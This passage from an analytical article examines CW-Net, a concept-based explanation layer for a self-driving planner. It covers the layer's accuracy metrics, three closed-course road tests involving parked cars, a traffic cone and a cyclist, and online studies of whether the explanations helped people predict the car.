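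Focal loss changes what the percentages mean. If 1 scene in 100 contains a cyclist and a network has no other information, it gets the lowest ordinary loss by always outputting 1 per cent. With the squared factor, its best constant output is about 15 per cent. A driver who sees 15 per cent therefore shouldn't assume that a cyclist is present in 15 out of 100 such cases. Focal loss makes C more likely to report rare concepts, but it usually causes more false alarms too.

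The 2024 preprint suggests that the planner might have performed poorly around cyclists because there were too few cyclist scenes or because the focal loss was ineffective. If the frozen encoders instead discarded information about cyclists, neither more labels nor a better loss for C would help.

### What other researchers can reproduce

According to the 2024 preprint, the team released its code and the data from its online study of how people responded to the explanations, but not the driving data or the weights of the trained models. Outsiders can therefore check the online study's statistics and run CW-Net on other problems, but they can't recompute the accuracy figures for Motional's planner or inspect the labelled scenes.

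Rountree and colleagues took the racing game's embeddings, actions and hand-made labels from the CW-Net release and trained CW-Net on them with its original architecture. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. They also applied CW-Net to the simulated aircraft, where it wrapped a policy learned by trial and error. So researchers can rebuild the method without Motional's data, though Julie Shah worked on both papers.

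To repeat the work on city driving, another team would need a trained planner that scores candidate trajectories, with access to the embeddings just before the scoring step. The published description of DriveIRL is only a partial guide, because its 2022 version scored trajectories from six hand-designed measurements. The team would also need recorded scenes in the planner's input format, a definition of each concept and labels for the scenes. The original planner could then supply the decisions to copy. The team might start with a planner that an outside group entered in a public competition based on nuPlan, the driving dataset that the CW-Net team used for its simulations. This would test whether the method works with a different planner, but it couldn't confirm the original numbers. Repeating the road tests would also require a car, a closed course, a safety driver and a backup system such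 as Lab2Car.

Six days after the Nature paper appeared, *Motional Open-Sources Dataset to Help Autonomous Vehicles Master Human-Like Reasoning* (Motional, 8 September 2026) announced nuReasoning, an open dataset of rare driving scenarios. Motional intends it for training end-to-end driving systems, whereas CW-Net's planner starts from a list of objects that the perception system has already identified. A few hundred of the original scenes, with their labels and labelling rules, would be more useful for checking CW-Net, because outsiders could see how often the labels are wrong and whether they ever differ between trajectories in the same scene.

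## How accurately CW-Net recognises concepts and copies the planner

CW-Net has to drive as the original planner drove, and its concept scores have to match what is happening on the road. In the tests the team published in November 2024, it copied the planner very well but recognised concepts badly. Good results on one task don't imply good results on the other, because a planner can drive well while displaying the wrong concepts.

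### Driving in simulation

The team measured driving on nuPlan, a dataset and simulator that Motional built for comparing planners. It contains 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software labelled the other road users and traffic lights in these recordings. nuPlan also sorts the recordings into common and rare types of situation, so researchers can see a planner's weak spots as well as its average performance.

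Researchers can test a planner on these recordings in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path and a program measures how far it is from the one the human driver took. The planner's mistakes don't affect where the car goes next, because the car in the recording always follows the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path. If the planner brakes too late, it has to plan the next step with the car closer to the lorry ahead.

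The CW-Net team used closed-loop simulation, which is much closer to real driving than open-loop testing. The two kinds of test can disagree. *Parting with Misconceptions* (2023) trained a network to correct the path produced by a rule-based planner, and the corrections greatly improved the open-loop results but gave no benefit in closed loop. An early version of the paper's approach won the first nuPlan challenge, a public competition between planners.

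The 2024 version of *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* calls the original planner "competitive with the top submissions" to the challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a stop. That is a good result for a planner that learned its scoring from data. Motional concluded from the 2023 challenge that purely learned planners couldn't yet compete for the top places, and that mixtures of rules and learning worked best. The original planner is partly such a mixture, since hand-written code produces 143 of its 146 candidates.

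The team then compared CW-Net with the original planner on three groups of 968, 1,099 and 919 scenes, using measures that included progress and collisions. According to the 2024 preprint, the two planners differed by less than 1 per cent on every measure. However, its table shows that two error measures differed by slightly more than 1 per cent when the car started from rest, both in CW-Net's favour. This small advantage is probably due to chance, because the team trained CW-Net to copy the original planner, not to improve on it.

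A difference of less than 1 per cent is reassuring for progress but less informative for collisions, because they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the original planner crashed in 20 of the 968 scenes. CW-Net could crash in 29, or 45 per cent more often, and still be within one percentage point. Chance alone could also produce a gap of that size, because a collision rate of about 2 per cent in 968 scenes is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. The simulations therefore rule out a large loss of safety but not a modest one.

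Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If CW-Net crashed in ten scenes that the original planner handled well, but did well in ten others where the original crashed, their collision rates would be identical. A safety driver used to the original planner would still be surprised by CW-Net. Counting the scenes where the two planners had different outcomes would reveal these differences.

Tomov describes the result differently, writing that the team benchmarked CW-Net "against top autonomous driving algorithms" and found a difference of less than 1 per cent. In the 2024 preprint, that figure compares CW-Net with the planner it wraps. The preprint describes CW-Net more loosely as "competitive" with other teams' planners. The comparison with the wrapped planner is the one that matters for CW-Net, because it isolates the effect of adding the concepts.

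### Agreement with the original planner

The team also measured how often CW-Net picks the same trajectory as the original planner. The 2024 preprint reports two figures for this "ranker accuracy", 94 and 95 per cent. Picking at random from about 140 candidates would match the planner's choice only about 0.7 per cent of the time, so agreement this high shows that the new layers learned to copy the planner closely.

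Ranker accuracy counts a success when CW-Net picks the same trajectory as the original planner, even if that trajectory hits a cyclist. It doesn't measure whether either planner chose well. It also doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so it would be a mistake to quote 95 per cent as the accuracy of the explanations.

CW-Net's choice differs from the original planner's in 5 or 6 per cent of cases, yet the simulated driving is almost the same. Many of the disagreements are probably between neighbouring candidates, such as braking at 2 metres per second squared and braking slightly harder. The planner also chooses again moments later, so a slightly different choice has little time to take effect. Ranker accuracy counts such a disagreement as a full error, the same as if one planner stopped and the other drove on.

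But easy scenes can raise the overall agreement and hide lower agreement in the scenes that matter. In DriveIRL's 2022 dataset, the car stood still throughout 29 per cent of the scenes. If CW-Net's test data had the same share and CW-Net matched the original planner in all of those, an overall agreement of 94 per cent would mean about 92 per cent in the remaining scenes. The car approached a stopped vehicle in only about 8 per cent of DriveIRL's scenes. In the worst case, all the disagreements would fall in scenes of this type, and CW-Net would differ from the planner in three-quarters of them. The near-equal results in simulation make this unlikely, but agreement broken down by type of situation would be more useful than a single figure.

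### Recognising the concepts

To test the concept scores, the team used labelled data that it had held back from training. A program counts a concept as detected if its score is high enough, then compares the result with the label. The 2024 preprint reports four measures, averaged over the concepts:

| Measure | What it means | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all yes-or-no answers that are right | 54% |
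| Precision | share of detections in which the concept is really present | 23% |
| Recall | share of the concept's real occurrences that CW-Net detects | 77% |
| F1 | a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 0.31 |

On average, CW-Net detects about three-quarters of a concept's occurrences, but about three-quarters of its detections are false alarms. Accuracy alone is hard to interpret when a concept is rare. If cyclists appear in 1 per cent of scenes, a program that never reports a cyclist is still 99 per cent accurate.

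F1 is designed to expose such a program, because it is high only when precision and recall are both high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Putting the two averages into this formula gives 0.35, not 0.31. The two figures are consistent because the mean of the concepts' separate F1 scores is generally lower than the F1 score calculated from mean precision and mean recall.

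The concepts' F1 scores varied widely around the mean, from 0.82 for "slow" to 0.00 for the cyclist concept. A score that rounds to 0.00 means the program either made at least about 400 mistakes for each correct detection or made no correct detections.

"Close", which applies when the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle, shows what these measures mean in practice. Its precision is 0.10, its recall 0.81 and its accuracy 0.45. Together, these three figures reveal how common the concept is in the test data. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which "close" is present. CW-Net detects $0.81\pi$ and misses $0.19\pi$. With a precision of 0.10, there are nine false alarms for each correct detection, or $7.29\pi$. The false alarms and the misses must together make up the 55 per cent of answers that are wrong:

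$$7.29\pi + 0.19\pi = 0.55, \qquad \pi \approx 0.07$$

In 1,000 cases, the results would look roughly like this:

| | CW-Net reports "close" | CW-Net doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle within 3 metres | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| No vehicle within 3 metres | 536 | 390 | 926 |
| Total | 596 | 404 | 1,000 |

CW-Net reports "close" in about 60 per cent of cases, but a vehicle is within 3 metres in only about 7 per cent. The chance of a vehicle being that close is 10 per cent when CW-Net reports "close" and about 3.5 per cent when it doesn't, so a driver learns very little either way. CW-Net's F1 score is 0.18, compared with 0.14 for a program that always reported "close".

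The driver sees percentages instead of these yes-or-no answers, and the percentages could be more informative. If "close" usually reads 55 per cent on an open road and 90 per cent beside a parked van, a driver can learn to watch for the rise, even though a program with a cut-off at 50 per cent would report "close" both times. Still, the percentage can't be the probability that the concept is present, because with that cut-off every detection scores at least 50 per cent, yet only about 10 per cent of detections are right.

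A higher cut-off would give fewer false alarms and more misses. Without precision and recall at several cut-offs, we can't tell whether the cut-off was badly chosen or the scores contain little information about the concept. The focal loss alone can't explain so many alarms for "close", because it raises the best constant output only to about 28 per cent for a concept present in 7 per cent of cases. The team may have given rare concepts extra weight in some other way, or used a lower cut-off.

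The 2024 figures don't support MIT News's claim that CW-Net identifies concepts accurately, though the team may have improved the concept layer since then. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, which appeared days after the Nature paper, reports that the paper's supplementary validation results still show errors in concept classification, but gives no figures. The 54 per cent figure describes the 2024 model and may be too low for the published one. MIT's announcement gives no percentage to support its claim of accuracy.

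### What a poor concept score reveals

The team argues in the 2024 preprint that if the concept layer can't use the frozen planner's embeddings to separate scenes with a concept from scenes without it, this shows that the planner hasn't learned the distinction. On this view, the weak F1 score of 0.31 is mostly a finding about the original planner, and it is useful to the engineers who have to improve that planner.

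The best and worst concepts fit this argument. "Slow" describes the car's own motion, which a planner must track to choose how hard to brake or accelerate. The low cyclist scores in the road tests reflected a gap in the planner. When the team investigated, it found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists, even though the perception system detected them. The planner in these tests therefore differed from the 2022 version of DriveIRL, whose listed inputs include cyclists.

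But the engineers couldn't have learned that from the score alone. The preprint's conclusion suggests too few cyclist scenes or an ineffective focal loss as causes. Either could have produced the same score, and retraining the concept layer might then have been enough to fix it. The Rundown reports that the planner "was not configured to consume cyclist inputs", which points to the missing inputs, but the engineers needed a separate analysis to find this out.

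"Close" is a harder case for the team's argument. The planner receives the position and size of each nearby vehicle and drives well in simulation, so it must make some use of distances. A precision of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that it can't tell when another vehicle is near. More plausibly, the planner doesn't need the distinction that the label makes. The 3-metre rule also covers cars alongside, which a planner that mainly chooses its speed can often ignore. Its embedding might then contain a good estimate of the gap in front but very little about the sides. In that case, the poor score would show a mismatch between the planner's categories and the label rather than a dangerous blind spot.

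The labels could also be responsible. A rule with a sharp limit counts a detection at 2.9 metres as correct and one at 3.1 metres as a false alarm, although the two scenes are almost identical. In dense traffic, many vehicles are just outside the limit. If the labels also contain mistakes, some of CW-Net's apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

Another possibility is that the embedding contains the information but the concept layer fails to extract it. That layer was trained to copy the planner's choices as well as to learn the labels, which may have made its scores describe the scene less accurately. The resulting leakage would also explain how CW-Net can agree with the original planner 94 or 95 per cent of the time while recognising many concepts poorly.

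Engineers with access to Motional's data could separate these causes by training two more classifiers on the same labels. One would use the frozen embedding, as CW-Net's concept layer does, but would be trained only to predict the labels, with no role in choosing a trajectory. The other would use the planner's original input, the list of nearby objects and the map. If the embedding classifier does much better than CW-Net, the fault lies in how the team trained the concept layer. If it does badly while the input classifier does well, the encoders have discarded the information or made it hard to extract, and the team's argument holds. If both do badly, the input may lack the information, as it did for cyclists, or the labels may be unreliable, and someone would have to check a sample of the scenes to decide which.

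## What the concepts revealed in three road tests

The team discovered the planner's missing cyclist inputs during road tests. The 2024 version of *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes three situations in which the safety driver had a theory about why the car stopped, the concept scores suggested a different explanation, and the team investigated. Its appendix mentions a fourth situation, which the team left out of its results after finding that the displayed concept hadn't caused the braking.

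### The car, the crew and the display

Three people rode in the car, which MIT News identifies as a Motional robotaxi. The safety driver drove it manually between tests and switched on self-driving at the start of each one. A support engineer ran CW-Net and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the testing. The display showed a map of detected objects, the planner's chosen trajectory in green, and the concept scores as percentages.

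The map and the green trajectory also gave the crew useful clues. If "approaching stopped vehicle" was high and the map showed no vehicle ahead, the fault was probably in the planner, not in perception. If the green trajectory ran through an obstacle and the car stopped anyway, something other than the planner had stopped it. The preprint attributes the driver's change of mind to the concept scores, but the driver could also see the rest of the display.

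Going by published accounts, CW-Net controlled the car only on private sites. According to the 2024 preprint, all the tests took place on a closed course or a private lot, and MIT News also describes a private track. Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas. According to The Rundown, a person was driving during the public-road recordings, which the team used in an online study. The crew could rearrange the scene on the private sites, but the three cases don't show how the explanations work in city traffic.

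The closed course had long, straight roads, while the lot was smaller and had many turns. As a rough check on the concept scores, the team compared them between the two sites. As one would expect, "right" scored higher in the lot and "straight" scored higher on the course. The differences were modest, and the largest, for "right", was a little under half a standard deviation.

The same comparison showed a strong bias towards "close" and "stop". In the preprint's plot, the "close" reading stays between about 50 and 100 per cent at both sites. The team concluded that the planner often confuses its surroundings with training scenes in which the car was near other vehicles and had to stop. So on the road too, only a change in "close" was informative.

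The three cases also involved different versions of CW-Net. The eight-label vocabulary has no label for cyclists, and the ten-label one lacks "close" and "approaching stopped vehicle", so the team must have used at least two separately trained concept layers. For the parked cars, the team used the parallel version, in which the original planner drives and the concept layer runs alongside without affecting the driving. The preprint doesn't mention using the parallel version for the cone or the cyclist, so the full version was presumably driving in those tests.

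### Parked cars near a pick-up zone

The car repeatedly stopped and got stuck near some parked vehicles, just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for the concept "close", which suggested that the parked vehicles were the cause.

To check, the driver took manual control, moved the car farther from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The "close" score fell and the car drove off. The team took this to confirm that the vehicles, not the zone, had kept the car stopped.

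The result fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the move changed both the car's distance from the parked vehicles and its position relative to the zone. If the vehicles were parked along the edge of the zone, moving away from them also meant moving away from the zone.

Switching self-driving off and on might also have helped. In simulation, the original planner was slightly weak at starting from a stop, and on a test track, Heim and colleagues saw the learned planner Urban Driver get stuck repeatedly after stopping. A restart could explain why the car got going again, but not why it kept stopping at this spot. The crew could have tested this by switching self-driving off and on without moving the car.

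Lab2Car, the safety layer below the planner, could have produced the same result. Its limits might have held the car beside the parked vehicles even if the planner had chosen to drive on. Moving the car away from them would then have both released it and lowered "close". When Heim and colleagues ran a search-based planner through Lab2Car, the car got stuck in one of nine narrow gaps on the private track. The green trajectory could have helped to identify the cause, since a path leading forward from a stationary car would have suggested that Lab2Car was holding it.

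Engineers could test this more cleanly by replaying the recorded scene twice, once with just the parked vehicles deleted and once with just the zone deleted. If the planner moved the car on only when the vehicles were gone, the driver's theory would be wrong.

Even this test works only if the planner can react to the zone separately. The published list of inputs for DriveIRL, the planner's predecessor, doesn't include pick-up zones. A planner with the same inputs could recognise a zone only from indirect clues, such as the vehicles parked in it. The driver's theory and the team's would then overlap.

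The display could not have supported the driver's theory, because the vocabulary that contains "close" has no label for a pick-up zone. The ten-label vocabulary does have one, and it was among the better concepts in the held-out data, with an F1 score of 0.44. If the team had repeated the approach with that concept layer, the driver could have seen whether the pick-up zone's score rose before the car stopped. That would have been a fairer comparison, since only the parked vehicles could appear on the screen in the original test.

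The team also fitted a line relating the "close" score to the car's speed across all its tests. They found that the score at which this line reaches zero speed accurately predicted when the car stopped and restarted beside the parked vehicles, which made "close" useful for anticipating a stop.

But the car's stopping may have raised the "close" score. If cars in the training data often stood still near other vehicles, a stationary trajectory could raise the score wherever the car was. The score can't have caused the stop in this test, because the parallel version was running.

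The new theory was useful to the driver, even if the team had the mechanism slightly wrong, because moving away from the parked vehicles got the car going.

### A stop beside a traffic cone

At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought it was stopping for the cone. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. Engineers call this phantom braking, which means braking for something that isn't there. The team suggested that the planner had matched the situation to training scenes labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", in which human drivers usually stop.

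The crew took the cone away and repeated the approach. The car stopped again at the same place, and both its speed and its score for "approaching stopped vehicle" followed much the same course as before. To compare the two runs, the team first stretched and compressed the time axis so that matching events lined up, a technique called time warping. It then calculated the L2 distance between the profiles, for which the standard formula is

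$$d = \sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - b_t)^2}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the values in the two runs at matching moments. A smaller distance means a closer match. Two scores that differed by 0.1 at each of 100 moments would have a distance of 1.

The 2024 preprint gives distances of 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. A large gap is to be expected, because random events presumably include long stretches of steady driving, and any two stops would look more alike than a stop and a stretch of steady driving. A comparison with the car's other stops would show whether these two runs were unusually similar.

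The 200 figure is also puzzling because, under the standard formula, two profiles of scores between 0 and 1 can't be more than 200 apart unless they contain over 40,000 moments. The baseline probably uses a different scale or version of the formula, so the ratio between 200 and 1.12 shouldn't be taken literally.

The more convincing evidence is that the car stopped again without the cone. This rules out the driver's theory that the car needed the cone in order to stop. It also rules out the theory that the software had mistaken the cone for a stopped vehicle, which would have made the driver and the display both partly right. If the software had made that mistake, removing the cone should have lowered the score and kept the car from stopping.

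The test doesn't identify what made the car stop. The car always stopped at the same location, so something about the place was probably responsible. The perception system might have detected a vehicle that wasn't there, perhaps because of another object nearby. The shape of the road or the route might also have resembled scenes in which cars queue. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, which would mean the perception system was working properly. The map on the display would have shown whether the perception system had detected a vehicle there.

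The timing of the score supports the team's explanation only if the score rose before the planner began braking the car. A peak shortly before the car stops doesn't show this. A car travelling at 5 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so the score may peak after braking has begun. The preprint's plots also average some readings over three seconds, which further blurs the order of events.

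The concept was still a better guide to the car's behaviour than the cone. Once the cone was gone, a driver who trusted the display would have expected another stop, while one who blamed the cone would have expected the car to drive past. Across the team's tests, the car tended to slow down when "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50 per cent, so a driver could watch for this at other locations. According to Tomov, the explanation helped the researchers understand the problem and eventually fix it.

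### The case the team dropped

The team recorded another instance of phantom braking in which the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, and at first treated it like the others. Its online study included a video of the event, and the explanation changed people's answers by a statistically significant amount, as it did for the other three events. Further analysis then showed that a failure in the trajectory generator, not the concept, had caused the braking.

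Tomov and colleagues found that DriveIRL's generator sometimes offers no suitable candidate. If every candidate brakes, the car brakes even on an empty road, whatever the concept scores are, because changing a score can't create a candidate that drives on.

The fault could also explain the high "approaching stopped vehicle" score. A trajectory that brakes hard resembles the way people drive when they approach a stopped vehicle, so the braking trajectory may have raised the score. The team's comparison of its two test sites supports this. The score was somewhat higher on the large course, which the team attributed to problems with the trajectory generator.

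This weakens the cone case. A generator that failed at one particular spot would make the car stop there with or without the cone, and the score would follow the same course both times. Removing the cone therefore can't distinguish a generator failure from the team's explanation. Engineers could distinguish them by checking the full list of candidate trajectories from when braking began. If the list included a reasonable trajectory that kept going, the reward layer rejected it, and the concept scores were involved. If it didn't, the generator caused the stop. The team may have checked this for the cone, since it knew how to do so for the fourth case, but the preprint reports only the test with the cone removed.

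The team notes that the explanation eventually led them to the fault in the generator. A wrong explanation can still be useful to an engineer who investigates it. It is more dangerous for a driver, who has no time to investigate and would believe the car had seen a vehicle.

Leaving the case out also makes the remaining results look better than they are. The explanation was wrong about the cause in one of the four situations the team originally selected. One in four isn't an error rate, because the team chose situations it found notable and the preprint doesn't report the total number of unexpected stops. The cases show that the concept scores can correct a driver's theory, but not how often the scores would mislead a driver.

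### A cyclist the planner didn't take into account

The last set of tests was about a stop that looked entirely correct. The driver drove manually toward a cyclist and switched on self-driving along the way. The cyclist crossed the road, swayed from side to side or stood still. The researchers asked the driver to switch over at a speed that felt safe, because that speed determined the car's speed afterwards. The chosen speed also let them measure the driver's confidence without asking questions.

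The car stopped for the cyclist every time, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent in every test. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The car built up speed from far back in the first round, but started from rest, closer to the cyclist, in the second.

The team later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner, which lacked cyclist inputs, had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The car's separate rule-based safeguards overruled the planner and stopped the car. MIT News credits CW-Net's explanations with revealing the dangerous trajectories, but according to the preprint, the low score only made the driver suspicious, and the later analysis established the cause.

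The driver's caution made sense, because the safeguards were the only software protecting the cyclist, and only the driver could step in if they failed. The driver had thought that the planner would avoid the cyclist and that the safeguards were its backup.

A lower speed also helps such safeguards a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

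A car braking firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, needs 6.4 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, but only 1.6 metres from 4 metres per second. These speeds are illustrative, since the preprint describes the driver's starts only as fast and slow.

Published descriptions of the safeguard differ. The preprint refers to "built-in rule-based systems", Tomov to a safety backup system, and MIT News to an emergency braking procedure that started when the car got too close. Either Lab2Car or a separate emergency brake could have stopped the car. Lab2Car was running at the time and can make the car yield to anything it predicts will cross the car's path.

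The difference affects how much danger the cyclist was in. Lab2Car plans several seconds ahead and can brake early, while an emergency brake acts at the last moment and leaves little room for error. Heim and colleagues point out that Lab2Car can't prevent every collision either, because it relies on predictions of where other road users will go, and a swaying cyclist is harder to predict than a stationary one.

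A score below 1 per cent could have meant several things. In the held-out data, the cyclist concept had a recall of 42 per cent, meaning that the program counted a cyclist as present in only 42 per cent of the scenes with one. It also did so in about 79 per cent of the scenes without one, since its accuracy was 21 per cent and cyclists were very rare in that data. The score was therefore no use for detecting cyclists even before the road tests, as one would expect from a planner without cyclist inputs.

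These results are hard to reconcile with road readings that never reached 1 per cent. The program that counted detections may have used a very low cut-off, or the empty test sites may have looked unlike any training scene with a cyclist. In either case, the score on the road might have been just as low with no cyclist there. A few runs on an empty road would have shown whether it was. Without them, the driver knew only that the score stayed low with a cyclist in plain view.

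If the full version was driving, the unchanging cyclist score was reason enough to be careful. The reward layer can't use a score that never changes, so the car was unlikely to plan around the cyclist, whether the fault was in the planner's inputs or in the concept layer.

The evidence that the display changed the driver's behaviour is suggestive. The driver became more careful after a series of successful stops, whereas people usually relax when a machine repeatedly gets something right, so habituation is an unlikely explanation. But a researcher and an engineer in the car could also see the display, and a remark from either could have had the same effect. No second driver repeated the tests without the concept scores.

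The gradual change also suggests that the display wasn't easy to use. A concept that stays near zero is less noticeable than one that suddenly rises, and the driver had to realise that "close to cyclist" should have been high. The Rundown, citing the team's project page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. The driver could repeat the same approach many times on a closed course, but a driver who met one cyclist on a public road would have only a few seconds to notice the missing response.

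Engineers could also have found this fault by comparing the planner's trajectory with the one the car finally followed. Heim and colleagues recommend this comparison, or replaying the scene in simulation, as they did for Urban Driver, because Lab2Car can hide a planner's unsafe behaviour. The comparison would have shown the planner's path running into the cyclist whatever the concept scores were, which is stronger and more direct evidence than a low score. CW-Net's advantage was that it gave the driver a reason for caution during the tests.

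## Whether the explanations helped people predict the car

The CW-Net team also ran online studies that showed people recorded drives with different explanations, allowing a proper comparison that the road tests lacked. The results depend a good deal on the task, because agreeing with an explanation, predicting the car and taking over from it in time are different abilities.

### Mental models, awareness, trust and takeover

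A mental model is a person's working idea of why the car acts as it does and what it will do next. It lasts from one drive to the next, so a safety driver who has learned that the planner ignores cyclists can use that knowledge on an unfamiliar street. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them at the moment. Researchers usually divide it into noticing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

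A person can understand the car's planner without noticing what is happening on the road, or the reverse. A driver who knows about the planner's blind spot may still miss a cyclist coming out from behind a van, while a driver who sees the cyclist may expect the car to slow down because he doesn't know about the blind spot.

If people predict the car better only while CW-Net's concept scores are on the screen, the display is adding to their situation awareness. If they still predict it better with the display off, they have learned something about the planner. A study could distinguish the two by letting one group practise with the scores and then testing everyone without them. Neither MIT News nor Tomov describes such a test.

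Trust is the willingness to rely on the car, and more of it isn't always better. Near the cyclist, the driver was right to rely on the planner less. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *What were they thinking* describes a study in which drivers who took control on their own initiative reported lower trust and fixed their gaze on the control that switches self-driving off. But a distrustful driver may also take over when the car was about to act correctly, and swerve into the next lane. A change in trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation worked, unless the researchers also know whether relying on the car was justified.

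To intervene safely, a driver has to notice the problem, decide to act, reach the controls in time and then drive well. A better mental model of the car helps the driver decide and can make them more alert beforehand, but it doesn't shorten the braking distance.

### The 2024 study of wrong beliefs

In the online study in the November 2024 preprint, 120 participants watched videos of the three road cases (the parked cars, the traffic cone and the cyclist) and learned what the safety driver had believed about each stop. Some videos came with an explanation based on CW-Net's concepts. The comparison was a generic sentence to the effect that the car had learned to drive from human drivers. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's belief, from 1 to 7. The team had concluded from its own analysis that the driver's beliefs were wrong, so it counted a lower rating as a better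 mental model.

The mean rating was 5.46 with the generic sentence and 3.37 with the concept explanation. The drop was statistically significant in each of the three cases, so the overall result wasn't due to just one unusually persuasive video.

The preprint gives an effect size of 1.58. An effect size of this kind, usually called Cohen's $d$, is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the answers:

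$$d = \frac{5.46 - 3.37}{s} = 1.58, \qquad s \approx 1.32$$

The concept explanation therefore shifted the average answer by about one and a half times the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, a shift of more than 0.8 times the spread is large. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, a random answer given with the concept explanation would be lower than a random answer given with the generic sentence about 87 per cent of the time.

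Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this wide. If the team split the participants into two groups of 60, the true difference would probably be between 1.6 and 2.6 points. The effect size is less certain because it depends on what the team averaged. If the team first averaged each person's answers over three videos, some of the variation cancelled out, making $s$ smaller and $d$ larger. In the extreme case where each person's three answers were unrelated, a $d$ of 1.58 for the averages would correspond to about 0.9 for single answers, which would still be a large effect.

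The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average, people who read the generic sentence clearly agreed with the driver, while people who read the concept explanation disagreed only slightly. Some people in the second group may have firmly rejected the driver's belief while others kept it, which would produce the same mean. The distribution of answers would show whether this happened.

### What the ratings can't distinguish

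Rejecting a wrong belief about the last stop is easier than predicting the next one. A participant may conclude that the car didn't stop for the cone and still not know whether it would stop again. The team could have asked participants what the car would do if somebody took the cone away, or if the driver moved the car farther from the parked vehicles. The crew had already found on the test site that it would stop again in the first case and drive off in the second, so the team could have marked the answers right or wrong without relying on its theory of the cause.

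The control sentence is also a very weak comparison. A car that learned from human drivers did so whether or not it stops, so reading this gives participants no reason to change their minds about the cone. The concept explanation names another possible cause, so participants can infer from the wording alone that the driver's theory may be wrong. The study shows that specific information changes people's minds more than empty information does, but not that concept scores do this better than a map of the detected objects, the planned trajectory or a short note from an engineer would.

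A more serious problem is that the driver's belief was wrong in every case. An explanation that made people doubt whatever a driver thought would have scored just as well as one that helped them tell right beliefs from wrong ones. To distinguish the two, the study would have needed some events in which the driver was right. In the table below, the ratings for wrong beliefs are close to those in the study, and the ratings for right beliefs are invented.

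| | Driver's belief is wrong | Driver's belief is right |
|---|---|---|
| Generic sentence | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Explanation that informs | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Explanation that only creates doubt | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The 2024 study collected only the first column, where the last two rows are identical.

The explanation also shifted participants' answers for the event that the team later dropped, even though it was wrong about the cause. Participants had no way to know this, and they reasonably responded to a plausible explanation as if it were true. A change in the ratings therefore can't confirm that people understood the car.

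For a driver, the value of the display depends on how often it is right. Let $q$ be the share of surprising stops in which the concept scores point to the true cause. Suppose that a correct explanation improves a driver's predictions by $g$ and a misleading one makes them worse by $l$. The display helps overall only if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a correct explanation raises the share of correct predictions by 20 percentage points and a misleading one lowers it by 30, the scores have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time for the explanations to help overall. The team used only events that seemed to show the display correcting the driver, which in effect set $q$, the share of explanations that are correct, close to 1. The study therefore estimates $g$, the gain from a correct explanation, and provides little evidence of how well people would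 predict the car over a month of ordinary test drives.

### Later studies of prediction

The revised paper came closer to testing the ability named in its title. According to MIT News, its online studies used driving situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what a self-driving car would do. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement.

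The details come from The Rundown, a technology news outlet, which drew on the Nature paper and the project page. One online study had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, on situation awareness, analysed 99 participants who had passed checks that they were paying attention. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations than with information about speed and steering, including during surprising events.

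Including experts was sensible because safety drivers and engineers are the people most likely to use CW-Net soon. Non-experts may read "approaching stopped vehicle" as a plain description of the road, while someone who works on planners may recognise a familiar failure. But nine people are too few to measure such a difference well, because the average of any measurement is uncertain by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in either direction. Experts could benefit twice as much as non-experts, or not at all, and the study might not detect it. The experts also worked for the company whose planner they were judging, so they may have known its quirks already.

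The 99-person study uses speed and steering as its control, which is much better than the generic sentence. Speed and steering describe the particular recording and help people predict what the car will do, since a car that is already slowing down will probably keep slowing for another second. If people predict better with concepts, the concepts give them useful information beyond speed and steering.

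The comparison isn't perfectly even, however, because the concept scores describe the planner's chosen trajectory, which covers the next few seconds, while speed and steering describe only the present. Some of CW-Net's labels also describe motion, such as "slow", "stop", "left" and "right". A high score for "stop" on a trajectory that hasn't begun may simply reveal the plan, so participants could predict the car better without understanding why it was going to stop. The fairest comparison would be with the planned trajectory itself, drawn on the map as in the test car, or with the planned speed in three seconds' time. If participants predicted the car better with concept scores than with that information, the improvement would have to come from the reasons the scores give.

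"Significantly improved" could describe a benefit that few drivers would notice. With two groups of about 50 people, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations is enough to reach statistical significance. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the concept group would predict the car better than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the display made no difference. The real effect may be larger.

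Attention checks can also distort a comparison. If a screen full of percentages is more tiring to follow than a display of the car's speed, more people in the concept group may fail the checks and be excluded from the analysis, leaving that group with unusually attentive people. Reporting how many people were excluded from each group would show whether this happened.

### Predicting a car that a person was driving

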